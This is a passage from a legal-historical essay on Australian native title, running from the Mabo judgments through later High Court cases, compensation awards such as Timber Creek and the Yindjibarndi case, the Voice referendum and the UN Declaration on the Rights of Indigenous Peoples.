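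The Court rejected the rule that the Crown owned all the land. The rule offended equality, and the land system could do without it, because radical title was enough to support every grant. The Court kept the doctrine of tenure, under which landholders hold their land from the Crown. Brennan thought it arguable that universal tenure had never suited the Australian colonies, but it was "far too late in the day" to replace it, and nobody could disturb the titles acquired under it.

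The judges could therefore overturn the rule with little disruption. Deane and Gaudron acknowledged that the practical effects would be largely, and probably completely, confined to land still under Aboriginal occupation or use. People with freehold titles would lose nothing. A test that weighs disturbance against benefit usually produces this result, because more people depend on land titles when a government has given away more land and did so longer ago. Under such a test, the people who lost the most have the worst prospects.

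Brennan also exempted an important rule from his own test. He held that judges should presume that parliament does not intend to let the Crown impair interests in land that the Crown has already granted, but this presumption does not protect native title. Brennan did require a clear and plain intention to extinguish native title, but an inconsistent grant was enough, even if the officials who made it had never thought about the people living there. Native title is in this respect weaker than any title granted by the Crown, and because all its holders are indigenous, this looks very like the inequality he objected to.

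The rule could be severe. In 1931 Queensland leased the two smaller islands, Dauar and Waier, to two outsiders for twenty years for a sardine factory. The lease protected the islanders' gardens and fishing. The factory later closed, the government cancelled the lease, and the islands went back into the reserve. Brennan still held that if the lease had been valid, it had permanently ended native title to both islands. Deane and Gaudron thought it probably had not. The judges left the question open and excluded the two islands from their order.

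The High Court declared that the Meriam people were entitled "as against the whole world" to possess, occupy, use and enjoy the land on Mer, except for land leased to a mission and any plots the government had validly taken for its own buildings. It also declared that Queensland could still extinguish the title, provided it complied with federal law. Eddie Mabo had died before the judgment, and only David Passi and James Rice remained as plaintiffs.

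### Whether governments had to pay

The judges split four to three on whether a government owes damages when it extinguishes native title by granting the land to someone else. Deane, Gaudron and Justice John Toohey thought it does, unless a statute clearly provides otherwise.

In Deane and Gaudron's view, native title is a true legal right that binds the Crown. The Crown can extinguish it by granting the land to someone else, and the new owner's title is good, but the Crown has wronged the people who held it. In the eighteenth century they had no remedy, because nobody could sue the Crown for this kind of wrong. After parliaments made governments liable to ordinary lawsuits, native title holders could claim damages within the usual time limits. If the federal parliament extinguished native title by statute, it would also have to provide the "just terms" that the constitution requires whenever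 it acquires property.

Brennan, Mason and McHugh disagreed that the government owed compensation for extinguishing native title. Justice Daryl Dawson's vote gave them a majority, although he thought that native title was never more than permission to stay. Brennan gave little argument for the result. He quoted a 1957 judgment in which Lord Denning said that the Crown would see that everyone with an interest under native law received proper compensation, but wrote that compensation was not the issue in this case. His reason seems to be that the power to extinguish rights comes with sovereignty, and that judges can decide whether a government used the power lawfully but not whether it used it well. That may explain why a grant to a settler is valid, but it doesn't explain why the government should be able to take the land without paying compensation.

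Time limits would have barred claims over nineteenth-century grants, which would have limited the number of people helped by the minority's rule. The rule mattered more for recent grants. The majority's rule was subject to the Racial Discrimination Act, which from 1975 limited how governments could treat native title.

### Dawson's dissent

Dawson agreed that the Crown had acquired sovereignty and the ultimate title to the land, but he concluded that any rights the Meriam held after annexation were new and existed only if the Crown accepted them. Before annexation, he reasoned, the Meriam held their land under no sovereign or under a different one. Afterwards, anyone with rights in land had to hold them under the Crown, so even a right that looked exactly like the old one was new. In his view, the Crown did not have to accept these rights formally, and a judge might infer acceptance if it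 left people in undisturbed possession. Whether the Crown had accepted them was a question of historical fact.

Dawson thought the facts were plain. The early governors of New South Wales received detailed instructions on how to grant land, but were told only to treat the inhabitants kindly, with no mention of any interest in the land. Governors Macquarie and Brisbane each set aside 10,000 acres for Aboriginal people at their own discretion, and not necessarily on land that those people had traditionally occupied. In 1835 the colonist John Batman claimed to have bought 600,000 acres near Port Phillip from local Aboriginal people, but the Crown refused to recognise the purchase. The British parliament passed statutes on the sale of "waste lands" in 1842 and 1846, on the premise that the Crown owned them. In 1848 Earl Grey, the minister for the colonies, wrote that grazing leases were not meant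 to stop Aboriginal people from hunting. Dawson thought this came too late to change anything, and squatters mostly ignored the resulting clauses.

In Dawson's view, a government that behaves like this for generations has shown clearly enough that it recognises no native title. He conceded that there might not be "a great deal to be proud of" in this history, but argued that a change in people's opinion of a policy does not change the law that came from it, and that a new policy was a matter for governments. He thought judges who revised the history would be attacking the foundations of the legal system under which they were deciding the case. He also had support from *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v United States* (1955), in which the US Supreme Court held that the government could end Indian title without paying for it, unless Congress had recognised the title as property.

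The majority's ruling strengthens Dawson's position. If the Crown could end native title whenever it chose by granting the land, without consent or payment, native title seems to have been little more than permission to stay.

Dawson's account of the Crown's intentions is less convincing. Officials ignored native rights because they assumed, or found it convenient to assume, that none existed. Someone who takes a thing believing it has no owner has not decided to abolish the owner's rights. Deane and Gaudron made a similar argument about New South Wales. Dawson's test also fits the Murray Islands badly, since the government there had reserved the land, removed intruders and let the islanders settle disputes by their own customs, which looks a lot like acceptance. He was right that the majority was changing the law, and Brennan openly overruled the earlier cases. But in Queensland, leaving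 the matter to government meant leaving it to the parliament that had passed the 1985 Act.

### Sovereignty without terra nullius

Critics object that the judges rejected terra nullius as a basis for owning land but kept it as a basis for governing. Brennan wrote that other European states had recognised British sovereignty over New South Wales under an "enlarged notion of terra nullius", a notion he found indefensible. But if the country was not terra nullius, Britain could have acquired it only by treaty or conquest, and Australian courts do not accept that either happened. Deane and Gaudron came close to saying that the British claim was invalid even by the standards of 1788. They wrote that international law at the time seems to have required some actual occupation, and that one could hardly argue that a prison camp at Sydney Cove occupied the hinterland of eastern Australia. They added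 that this weakness in the claim was not a problem in domestic law.

One reply is that nobody had asked the judges to decide on sovereignty. The legal scholar Garth Nettheim (1992), in *Mabo case*, noted a month after the judgment that it was not in issue. The plaintiffs accepted that Britain had settled the islands, as Toohey recorded in a passage that the NFSA, Australia's national film and sound archive, reproduces on its website. They had good reason to accept this after *Coe v Commonwealth* (1979), in which Paul Coe, a lawyer from the Wiradjuri people of New South Wales, asked the High Court to hear a claim that Aboriginal people were a sovereign nation. Mason, sitting alone, refused to let him plead it, and the refusal stood because the judges divided two against two on appeal. Even Justice Kenneth Jacobs, who would have let Coe argue about land, held that an Australian court could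 not hear a challenge to British sovereignty.

The High Court gets its authority from a constitution that the British parliament enacted, so judges who ruled that Britain had never acquired Australia would have undermined their own right to make the ruling. Brennan also suggested that Queensland's uninterrupted control of the islands had consolidated the Crown's title, however that title began.

These are good reasons for a domestic court to decline to rule on sovereignty, but they do not show that Britain acquired it justly, and Brennan did not claim that they did. The objection has more force against his answer to the narrower question of what law applied after annexation, which he agreed judges could decide. He gave the people of a settled colony the same protection for their land as a conquered people. But a conquered people also keeps the rest of its law, including its criminal and family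 law, until the new ruler changes it. Brennan did not extend the comparison that far, and held that English law had bound everyone in the colony. Mason rejected a new Wiradjuri claim to sovereignty in 1993. In *Walker v New South Wales* (1994), he held that the state's criminal law applied to Aboriginal people as it did to everyone else.

### Whether terra nullius was ever Australian law

According to the Australian Dictionary of Biography, terra nullius had been "at the heart of Australian law since 1788". Many Australians learned this version of the history, largely from the historian Henry Reynolds. In *The Law of the Land* (1987), which Deane and Gaudron cited, Reynolds argued that Britain had treated Australia as terra nullius even though its officials soon learned that Aboriginal people had territories of their own. Michael Connor attacked this account in *The Invention of Terra Nullius*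 (2005), arguing that the colonisers had not used the phrase and that historians had made up a doctrine for the High Court to overturn.

Connor is largely right about the wording. In *Brown*, Stephen wrote of waste lands, and in *Cooper* the Privy Council wrote of territory "practically unoccupied". In a 2007 article on the history of the phrase, Fitzmaurice agreed that the colonisers had not used it to justify taking Australia. But he traced the phrase to older natural-law arguments about the rights of the first taker, which Europeans had used both to defend colonisation and to condemn it.

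British officials also disagreed with one another. The 1836 letters patent for South Australia reserved the rights of Aboriginal people to land they occupied, though this did little for them in practice. That year Stephen Lushington, a leading English lawyer whom Batman's party had consulted, advised that he did not think the Crown yet had the right to the territory around Port Phillip. In 1841 James Stephen, the senior official at the Colonial Office, noted that South Australian tribes had "proprietary rights in the Soil". In 1847 his cousin Alfred ruled in *Brown* that the Crown was the only proprietor of the waste lands of New South Wales.

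None of this weakens the decision in *Mabo* much. The judges overruled the rule in *Brown* that the Crown had owned all the land since settlement. That rule was certainly Australian law, and High Court judges had repeated it in 1913, 1959 and 1975. The Meriam would have won on the same reasoning even if Brennan had never written the words "terra nullius".

The dispute matters more for deciding what part the law played in the dispossession. Deane and Gaudron held that the courts had supplied its legal justification and had made it unlawful for Aboriginal people to defend their land. Brennan wanted to dispel the idea that the common law, rather than governments, had made them trespassers. For the early decades, the evidence fits Brennan's account better. In 1804 three Aboriginal men told Governor King that settlers had driven them from the banks of the Hawkesbury River, the only place where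 they could get food, and asked to keep some places further down. King thought the request just and promised no more settlements there. The colony broke the promise some forty years before *Brown*.

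## What native title returned in Australia, 1993 to 2026

The *Mabo* judges decided a single claim and provided no procedure for others. States had kept granting land after the Racial Discrimination Act took effect on 31 October 1975 as if nobody held native title to it, and the decision meant some of those grants might be invalid. The federal Native Title Act 1993 validated the doubtful grants, entitled native title holders to compensation for what they had lost through them, and let other groups bring claims. Western Australia had meanwhile passed a statute replacing native title with weaker rights, but the High Court struck it down in 1995.

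Courts have since recognised native title over nearly half of Australia. Most of it is a right to use land alongside a pastoralist or other leaseholder, and none of it includes a right to stop a mine.

### How a claim works

Claimants file in the Federal Court. The state or territory government responds, and pastoralists, mining companies and local councils often join as parties. Under section 223 of the Native Title Act, the claimants must show that they hold rights under the traditional laws they acknowledge and customs they observe, and that those laws and customs connect them with the land. The common law must also recognise the rights, which usually depends on whether a government has extinguished them. Elders give evidence, and anthropologists and historians write reports tracing the group back to the people who held the land when Britain claimed it.

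Few claims go to a full trial. If the government accepts the evidence, the parties can draft an agreement and a judge can approve it. According to the National Native Title Tribunal's *Statistics* (2026), courts had made 674 determinations by 10 April 2026, including 532 by consent, 57 after litigation and 85 that nobody opposed. State governments have great influence over the outcome because they choose which claims to fight.

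Courts found native title in all or part of the area in 546 cases, and none in 128. Landowners can also apply, to confirm that no native title remains before they sell or build, so the 128 cases aren't all claims that Indigenous peoples lost. In New South Wales, these applicants include Aboriginal land councils.

The Yindjibarndi people of the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia, filed their claim in July 2003 and won it in November 2017, as Justice Stephen Burley recounts in *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026). They hold two kinds of title, neither of which includes minerals. Exclusive title covers part of the land and gives them the right to possess, occupy, use and enjoy it "to the exclusion of all others". Non-exclusive title covers the rest and lets them enter, camp, hunt, fish, gather plants, hold ceremonies and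 look after important sites, but not decide who else comes in.

The exclusive part of the Yindjibarndi's title covers a reserve and blocks of vacant Crown land. The court applied sections 47A and 47B of the Act to all of this land. Those sections require judges to disregard earlier extinguishment on some reserves and vacant Crown land if the claimants were occupying the land when they filed. This part of the title therefore depends on legislation as well as on *Mabo*.

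Claimants also gain some bargaining power before a court decides their claim. Once the claim is on a public register, they have a right to negotiate over new mines, but a mine can go ahead without their consent. If there is no agreement after six months, the company can ask the National Native Title Tribunal, a federal agency, to decide. The Tribunal has very rarely refused a mine, and the Act bars it from requiring the company to pay a share of profits or production as a condition.

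### *Wik* and the 1998 amendments

When parliament passed the Act, it assumed that leases extinguished native title, and the Act's preamble lists "freehold or leasehold estates" as examples of grants that did so. This mattered because pastoral leases, under which graziers run sheep or cattle on Crown land, covered about 40 per cent of the country.

In *Wik Peoples v Queensland* (1996), the High Court held by four votes to three that a Queensland pastoral lease did not necessarily extinguish native title. The majority reasoned that these leases were created by statute for huge areas of unfenced country, and that parliament had not meant to let graziers expel the people who lived there. Native title could coexist with the lease, but the grazier's rights prevailed where the two conflicted. Gerard Brennan, by then Chief Justice, dissented. He thought a lease gave the leaseholder exclusive possession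 and so left no room for native title, and he had reasoned the same way about the sardine-factory lease in *Mabo*.

Graziers lost no rights under *Wik*, but many feared that they would, and John Howard's government amended the Act in 1998. The amendments listed many kinds of lease that would be treated as having extinguished native title. They validated grants governments had made since 1994 on the assumption that pastoral leases had extinguished it, raised the threshold for registering a claim, and allowed states to replace the right to negotiate with weaker procedures in some areas. They also capped compensation for the complete loss of native title at the amount payable for taking freehold. In 1999 the UN committee that monitors the convention against racial discrimination criticised the amendments for favouring governments and other landholders over native title holders.

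Some of the amendments helped Indigenous groups. They introduced sections 47A and 47B and created Indigenous land use agreements, voluntary contracts that bind all the native title holders in an area once registered. The Tribunal's register held 1,534 of these agreements in April 2026.

### How the High Court narrowed the title

Sean Brennan's *Native Title in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) describes a phase of "judicial retrenchment" that began about a decade after *Mabo*. An earlier case had already settled how freehold affects native title.

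In *Fejo v Northern Territory* (1998), the Larrakia people claimed land near Darwin that the Crown had granted in freehold in 1882 and taken back in 1927. The judges held unanimously that the grant had ended native title completely, and that the title did not revive when the land returned to the Crown. Even a freehold grant that lasted only a few years, over land that was never built on, therefore ended native title permanently. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 131* (2025), Justice James Edelman has since appeared to doubt that extinguishment has to be permanent, though no other judge joined him.

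*Western Australia v Ward* (2002) concerned the Miriuwung and Gajerrong people of the East Kimberley. The majority treated native title as a bundle of separate rights, which a government can extinguish one at a time. A Western Australian pastoral lease left Aboriginal people free to hunt and gather on unenclosed land, but it permanently ended their right to decide who could enter. That is why so much native title is non-exclusive. The judges also held that any native title right to minerals would have ended in 1904, when the state made itself the owner of all minerals on land that it had not yet granted. Treating the rights separately helps claimants when a limited grant leaves some of them intact. But under *Fejo*, the rights that a grant extinguishes do not revive when it expires.

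The Yorta Yorta, whose country lies along the Murray and Goulburn rivers, lost their entire native title claim. The trial judge, Howard Olney, found in 1998 that the "tide of history" had washed away their traditional law before the end of the nineteenth century. He relied heavily on the memoirs of Edward Curr, a squatter who had grazed sheep there in the 1840s. He also relied on an 1881 petition in which 42 Aboriginal people asked the governor of New South Wales for land to farm, because settlers had taken the land of their ancestors. Olney read the petition as their own evidence that they had given up their traditional way of life.

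In *Yorta Yorta v Victoria* (2002), the High Court upheld the rejection of the Yorta Yorta people's native title claim by five votes to two. The majority held that, to hold native title, a people must have acknowledged its laws and observed its customs "substantially uninterrupted" since Britain claimed sovereignty. Customs can adapt, but if a people loses its system of law and later revives it, courts treat the revived system as a new one. The reason for the break makes no difference, even if settlers drove the people off their land or officials forbade them to speak their language.

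Brennan held in *Mabo* that native title comes from a people's own law, so it is hard to see what a court could recognise once that law has ceased to operate. But the continuity requirement allows a government to defend against a claim by proving that its predecessors destroyed the claimants' society. The judges could have required less continuity, or presumed it unless the government proved otherwise. A presumption would at least have spared claimants from having to document their ancestors' customs using records mostly written by the people who displaced them.

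### How much land

The most quoted figure in this field is the share of Australia "covered by determinations", which was 55.2 per cent on 1 April 2025 according to the National Native Title Tribunal's *Native Title Determinations and Claimant Applications* (2025). A determination is a court's decision on whether native title exists, so the figure includes land where a court found that it does not.

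| State or territory | Covered by a determination | Under a pending claim | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 88.2% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| South Australia | 67.2% | 4.3% | 28.4% |
| Queensland | 48.3% | 7.5% | 44.3% |
| Northern Territory | 27.9% | 5.5% | 66.5% |
| New South Wales | 13.9% | 21.8% | 64.3% |
| Victoria | 12% | 26.7% | 61.2% |
| Tasmania | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Australian Capital Territory | 0% | 2.7% | 97.3% |
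| Australia | 55.2% | 8.4% | 36.4% |

George Driver's fact-check for the news agency AAP, *Indigenous 'ownership and control' figure vastly overstated* (2025), reports that exclusive native title covers 15.4 per cent of the country and non-exclusive title about 31 per cent. Together they cover about 46 per cent, so some nine points of the headline figure must be land where courts did not recognise any native title.

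Even exclusive title gives its holders limited control. They cannot sell the land, and Leon Terrill, a land-rights expert at the University of New South Wales, told Driver that mining often goes ahead without their consent. On non-exclusive land, the leaseholder generally has control, according to Jon Altman of the Australian National University. The government's land target, a 15 per cent increase by 2030, doesn't distinguish between exclusive and non-exclusive title. *Target 15*, by Regional Insights for Indigenous Communities, explains that the target counts all land under Indigenous "legal rights or interests", so a right to fish on a cattle station adds as much to the total as ownership of the same area.

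The contrast between Western Australia and Victoria follows from the rules in *Fejo* and *Yorta Yorta*. Much of Western Australia is desert or cattle country that the Crown never sold, and many Aboriginal people there remained on or near their own land. In Victoria, pastoralists took most of the useful land within about twenty years of Batman's arrival in 1835, and the colony later sold much of it as freehold. No Victorian claim succeeded until 2005, when the Wotjobaluk and neighbouring peoples won theirs in the west of the state. In 2010 the Victorian parliament created a separate system of negotiated settlements, largely because native title had returned so little.

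No court has made a native title determination in Tasmania, and no claim is pending. Colonists killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in the 1820s and early 1830s, and the government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island. Their descendants are still a community, but they would find it extremely difficult to prove the continuity that native title requires. They have recovered land mainly through the Aboriginal Lands Act 1995, under which the state parliament has transferred some islands and historic sites.

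### Land returned by statute and agreement

Parliaments had begun returning land well before *Mabo*. After the Aboriginal plaintiffs lost *Milirrpum v Nabalco* in 1971, the federal parliament passed the Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act 1976. The Act transferred existing reserves to Aboriginal land trusts and let traditional owners claim unused Crown land until 1997. About half of the Northern Territory is now Aboriginal land under the Act, which helps explain why native title determinations cover so little of the Territory.

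The trusts hold a form of freehold that nobody can sell. Claimants had to prove only that they were a local descent group with spiritual responsibility for the land and a traditional right to forage over it, not that their legal system had continued unbroken since British sovereignty. Traditional owners can also refuse mineral exploration on their land, a power native title has never provided. The federal government can override a refusal only by declaring that the national interest requires it.

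The land at issue in *Milirrpum* was the exception. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commonwealth v Yunupingu and compensation for native title* (2025), the 1976 Act did not return the mining sites because the government had already removed them from the Arnhem Land reserve.

South Australia transferred over 100,000 square kilometres to the Pitjantjatjara and their neighbours in 1981. Altman estimates that 12.6 per cent of Australia is held under land-rights statutes or as Aboriginal reserves, and he considers these rights arguably better than exclusive native title. Adding this to the 15.4 per cent under exclusive native title gives 28 per cent, while Driver's other method, based on Productivity Commission figures, gives 31.5 per cent. Both totals may count some land twice.

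Negotiated agreements have sometimes returned more than courts were willing to. In 2006 a judge found that the Noongar people held native title in Perth, but an appeal court set the finding aside in 2008 because he had not properly examined whether their customs had continued from one generation to the next. The state then negotiated a settlement, which took effect in 2021. The Noongar gave up their native title claims across the south-west, which they might well have failed to prove. In return they received a package that the state valued at A$1.3 billion, including yearly payments into a trust and up to 320,000 hectares of land.

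### Timber Creek

Governments had promised compensation in 1993, but the High Court did not decide how to calculate it until *Northern Territory v Griffiths* (2019). Between 1980 and 1996, the Northern Territory had granted land and built public works in Timber Creek, a small town on the Victoria River. These acts affected 1.27 square kilometres where the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples held non-exclusive native title.

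The judges divided the loss into two parts. One was economic loss, meaning the market value of the rights, which they worked out starting from the freehold value of the land. All the lots together would have been worth A$640,500 as freehold. The claimants' rights were worth less because they could not keep others out, and the three courts that heard the case disagreed about how much to deduct for this.

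| | Trial judge, 2016 | Full Federal Court, 2017 | High Court, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of freehold value | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Economic loss | A$512,400 | A$416,325 | A$320,250 |
| Simple interest | A$1,488,261 | A$1,183,121 | A$910,100 |
| Cultural loss | A$1,300,000 | A$1,300,000 | A$1,300,000 |
| Total | A$3,300,661 | A$2,899,446 | A$2,530,350 |

Interest came to nearly three times the economic loss because the government had held the money for decades. It was simple interest because the claimants had not shown they would have invested the money and earned interest on interest.

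Compensation for cultural loss is payment for damage to a people's spiritual connection with its land. This damage has no market price, so the High Court asked what amount Australian society would regard as appropriate. The government had argued that the lots were a tiny part of the claimants' country. The judges compared each act to a hole punched in a single large painting and said they had to consider the damage to the whole painting. They upheld the trial judge's award of A$1.3 million.

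### Federal acts before 1975

The claimants in *Griffiths* could recover compensation because the Northern Territory had acted after the Racial Discrimination Act took effect on 31 October 1975. The view of four judges in *Mabo* that governments owed nothing for extinguishing native title still applied to state grants made before that date.

*Commonwealth v Yunupingu* (2025) changed this for the federal government, which had run the Northern Territory directly from 1911 to 1978. According to the High Court's judgment, the claim concerned land on the Gove Peninsula that the Commonwealth had taken for itself or granted to others between 1939 and 1969. In the 1950s and 1960s it granted four leases there for mining bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The Yolngu plaintiffs in *Milirrpum* had fought these mines. Galarrwuy Yunupingu, who had interpreted for the elders in that case, brought the new claim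 for his Gumatj clan but died before the High Court decided it.

The Commonwealth argued that the constitution's requirement of "just terms" did not apply to its laws for territories. The High Court had held this in 1969, but the judges unanimously overruled that decision. The Commonwealth also argued that extinguishing native title was not an acquisition of property. It accepted that native title was property, but said the title had always been liable to end if the Crown granted the land, so holders who lost it this way had lost nothing they were entitled to keep.

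All seven judges rejected the Commonwealth's argument. The Australian Government Solicitor, whose lawyers acted for the Commonwealth, summarises the reasoning of the four who wrote the main judgment. A valid law can end any common-law right, so governments' power to extinguish native title does not imply that it has a special weakness. Aboriginal law did not make these rights depend on the Crown choosing not to end them, and a court that added this condition would be recognising lesser rights than the people held. It would also deny native title holders the equality before the law on which *Mabo* rested. Justice Edelman added that the Commonwealth's argument would reduce native title to a revocable permission to occupy, which is very close to Justice Dawson's view of it in his *Mabo* dissent.

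The decision supports the view of Deane and Gaudron, who wrote in 1992 that the Commonwealth would have to provide just terms. It also removes part of the inequality in Brennan's judgment, but only for the Commonwealth, because the constitution doesn't require the states to pay for property they take. A clan can now seek compensation for land the Commonwealth leased to a miner in the 1960s, but not for land Queensland leased in the same decade.

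The judgment did not automatically bring the Gumatj any money. Fellows and Mills point out in *‘Just terms’, native title and the territories*, a briefing for the Australian parliament, that the Gumatj still had to return to the Federal Court and prove their native title and their loss. The Commonwealth had warned the judges of "a vast but presently unquantifiable liability". The judgment doesn't put anyone's freehold at risk, because the Native Title Act validated the old grants and left compensation as the only remedy.

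### The Yindjibarndi award

The largest award so far went to the Yindjibarndi on 12 May 2026. While their claim was undecided, Western Australia granted mining leases and other licences on the land to companies in the Fortescue group, founded by the billionaire Andrew Forrest. The Yindjibarndi wanted a royalty, but Fortescue would not agree to their terms. In 2009 the Tribunal allowed the grants to go ahead without an agreement, and the Yindjibarndi lost their appeals. Mining at the Solomon Hub, a group of large open pits, began in 2012.

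The company has fenced off more than 135 square kilometres, which the Yindjibarndi cannot enter without permission. Burley found that the mine had completely destroyed 124 heritage sites. The government had approved all of this destruction without the agreement of the Yindjibarndi corporation. Middleton Cheedy, a witness, told the court that watching the ore trains pass meant watching his country being carried away. The mine is expected to operate until about 2045, but Burley thought the land would not be fit to return before 2090 and would never be as it was. The mine has not legally extinguished native title, so the Yindjibarndi still hold exclusive title to much of the fenced area, although they may be unable to walk on it freely for most of this century.

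The Yindjibarndi asked for A$1.8 billion, including A$1 billion for cultural loss. Justice Burley awarded A$150 million for cultural loss and estimated economic loss at about A$100,000. The court's final orders on 1 July set economic loss at A$136,757, plus A$217,152 in compound interest, according to Mondaq's *Yindjibarndi And WA Government To Appeal $150 Million Federal Court Native Title*. The total was about a twelfth of what they had sought.

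Economic loss was so small because Burley started from freehold value, as the High Court had done in *Griffiths*. The only evidence of that value came from a valuer who had treated the land as remote country suited mainly to grazing. He valued it at between A$4.79 and A$21.35 a hectare, depending on the place and the date. At his 2010 mining lease figure of A$5.14, the whole fenced area would have been worth about A$70,000. By contrast, the town lots at Timber Creek had averaged about A$5,000 a hectare. Burley then halved the value where the title was non-exclusive, made further deductions where a licence did less damage or would expire, and counted overlapping licences only once.

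The Yindjibarndi's lawyers had proposed a different measure, based on the roughly 0.5 per cent of ore value that they said Pilbara miners commonly pay traditional owners for their agreement. They argued that this was the real market price of the rights, which put the economic loss above A$800 million. Burley assumed for the sake of argument that miners do make such deals, but still rejected the claim. He thought *Griffiths* capped economic loss at freehold value. The minerals belonged to the state, and a royalty would measure the miner's gain rather than the Yindjibarndi's loss, so the assessed loss would rise and fall with the price of iron ore. He also found it odd that temporarily suspending native title should bring far more compensation than extinguishing it. In any case, Western Australia's Mining Act rules out compensation based on mineral value or royalties, and he did not think the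 expert evidence had proved the sum.

This is hard to fault as an application of *Griffiths*, since a freehold farmer in the same place would not own the iron ore either. But the land is valued so low only because the valuer left out the ore, and the state owns the ore because colonial and state parliaments took it without paying the people who lived there. That uncompensated taking, around 1900, therefore reduces the compensation for another taking a century later. Unlike the Yindjibarndi, a farmer can also usually use the money to buy similar land elsewhere.

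For cultural loss, the state had proposed between A$5 million and A$10 million, and Fortescue no more than about A$8 million. Burley gave weight to the scale of the destruction, the strength of the evidence for the people's spiritual ties, and the near-pristine condition of the country before mining. At the Timber Creek rate per square kilometre, compensation for the 563 square kilometres under licence would have been about A$576 million, which he rejected as excessive. His award was roughly a quarter of that rate, although the Yindjibarndi held the stronger, exclusive title over much of the land. He also refused compensation for a bitter split among the Yindjibarndi over whether to make a deal with Fortescue, because he was not satisfied that the company had caused it.

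Earlier in 2026, another Federal Court judge also valued cultural loss far above economic loss, in a claim over the McArthur River mine in the Northern Territory. The National Native Title Tribunal's *Compensation Decision Gudanji Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa Marra Peoples v Northern Territory* (2026) reports that she put economic loss at about A$743,000 and cultural loss at A$60 million. She then deducted 10 per cent for benefits the claimants had received under an earlier agreement. In both cases, nearly all the money depends on a judge's sense of what society would think fair, so the amounts are hard to predict and easy to challenge on appeal.

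All three main parties have appealed to the Full Court of the Federal Court. The Yindjibarndi voted unanimously in July to challenge the amount. Western Australia's attorney-general, Tony Buti, said in August that the state supported compensation but wanted clearer law for future settlements (Xinhua, *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue*, 2026). Fortescue had accepted in a May statement that the Yindjibarndi were entitled to compensation (Reuters, *Australian miner Fortescue to pay $108 million for damage to Indigenous group's*). It lodged the last appeal in September (McNamara, *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court's native title compensation ruling*, 2026).

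The appeals could also affect royalty negotiations beyond the Yindjibarndi case. A company may save money by refusing to pay a royalty if it then owes only the grazing value of the land and a modest sum for cultural loss. An award of A$150 million makes refusing riskier, and a larger award on appeal would increase that risk.

### The Voice referendum

Native title gives a people rights over land and a corporation to manage them, but no power to make laws. In 2017, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander delegates from across the country met at Uluru and issued a statement seeking political representation. They described their sovereignty as never ceded or extinguished and as coexisting with the Crown's, but asked only for a representative political body, a "Voice" guaranteed by the constitution, followed by a process of agreement-making and truth-telling.

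Supporters of the Voice wanted a constitutional guarantee because parliament had abolished the previous national body. The Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Commission, which had elected members and controlled some spending, lasted from 1990 to 2005. The amendment that Anthony Albanese's government put to voters on 14 October 2023 would have let the Voice make representations to parliament and the government on matters relating to Indigenous people. The Voice would have had no veto, and parliament would have decided its membership and powers.

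About 60 per cent of voters rejected the Voice. A constitutional amendment needs a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states, and the Voice failed in all six. Opponents argued that it would divide Australians by race and lead to litigation, and that the government had not explained how it would work. Some Aboriginal opponents, including Senator Lidia Thorpe, thought an advisory body would be too weak and wanted a treaty first. Remote polling places with mostly Indigenous voters generally returned yes majorities, often large ones.

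The referendum result is an imperfect measure of what Australians would accept, because they voted on only one proposal and constitutional referendums usually fail. Still, the Voice would have taken no land and cost landholders nothing, so the fear of disturbing existing titles, which had limited *Mabo*, cannot account for its defeat. Some states have gone a little further. South Australians elected an advisory Indigenous Voice to their state parliament in 2024, and Victoria's parliament approved a treaty in 2025 that provides for a permanent elected Aboriginal body. Both bodies rest on ordinary statutes, so a later parliament can abolish them, as the federal parliament abolished the commission.

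## The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, 2007

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted on 13 September 2007, applies to indigenous peoples everywhere, whereas *Mabo* changed only Australian law. On paper it also goes much further than native title, covering land, self-government, compensation and consent. But it is not binding, and Australia was one of four states that voted against it. Its main legal effect has been in Canada, where the federal parliament and the legislature of British Columbia passed laws to implement it. In October 2026 British Columbians elected a government that had promised to repeal the provincial law.

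### The drafting

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, produced the first treaty on indigenous peoples in 1957, which required governments to assimilate them. A 1989 treaty dropped that aim. It is still the only binding treaty devoted to indigenous peoples, but many governments did not join because they feared it would encourage secession.

Indigenous organisations had by then written principles of their own. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and UNDRIP Background*, the opening chapter of a 2023 inquiry report, the Declaration began in community meetings in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Two movements that grew out of these meetings, one in Canada and one at Standing Rock in South Dakota, took their documents to the UN in 1977. A UN working group of independent experts started drafting in 1985, with indigenous delegates present.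 Its chair, the Greek lawyer Erica-Irene Daes, wrote that no other UN human rights text had involved its intended beneficiaries so directly. The group's parent body approved the draft in 1994.

In 1995 the UN gave the draft to a working group of governments, which negotiated for eleven years and weakened two provisions. The 1994 draft gave indigenous peoples a right to restitution of land taken without their consent, with compensation only if restitution was impossible. The final text gives them a right to redress "by means that can include restitution". The draft also let them require a government to obtain their consent before approving a project on their land. Under the final text, the government must consult them "in order to obtain" consent.

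African governments secured the last important change to the declaration in 2007, when negotiators added words protecting the territorial integrity of states. The UN General Assembly had postponed the vote in December 2006, largely because these governments feared secession. According to the Australian committee, indigenous representatives deliberately accepted such a limit because the same fear had kept governments from joining the 1989 treaty.

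### What the preamble condemns

The preamble condemns all doctrines that advocate the superiority of some peoples over others on racial, religious, ethnic or cultural grounds. It calls them "racist, scientifically false, legally invalid, morally condemnable and socially unjust". Brennan had given the same reasons in *Mabo*. However, the General Assembly has no power over land titles, so nobody gained or lost land through this declaration.

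The Declaration names neither terra nullius nor discovery. Its condemnation plainly covers the version of terra nullius that ranked peoples by their social organisation. Whether it covers discovery is slightly less clear, since a government could argue that the doctrine only kept European states away from coasts that other European states had claimed, and did not rank peoples. That would be a weak defence, because only Christian states could use the doctrine, but the wording allows it.

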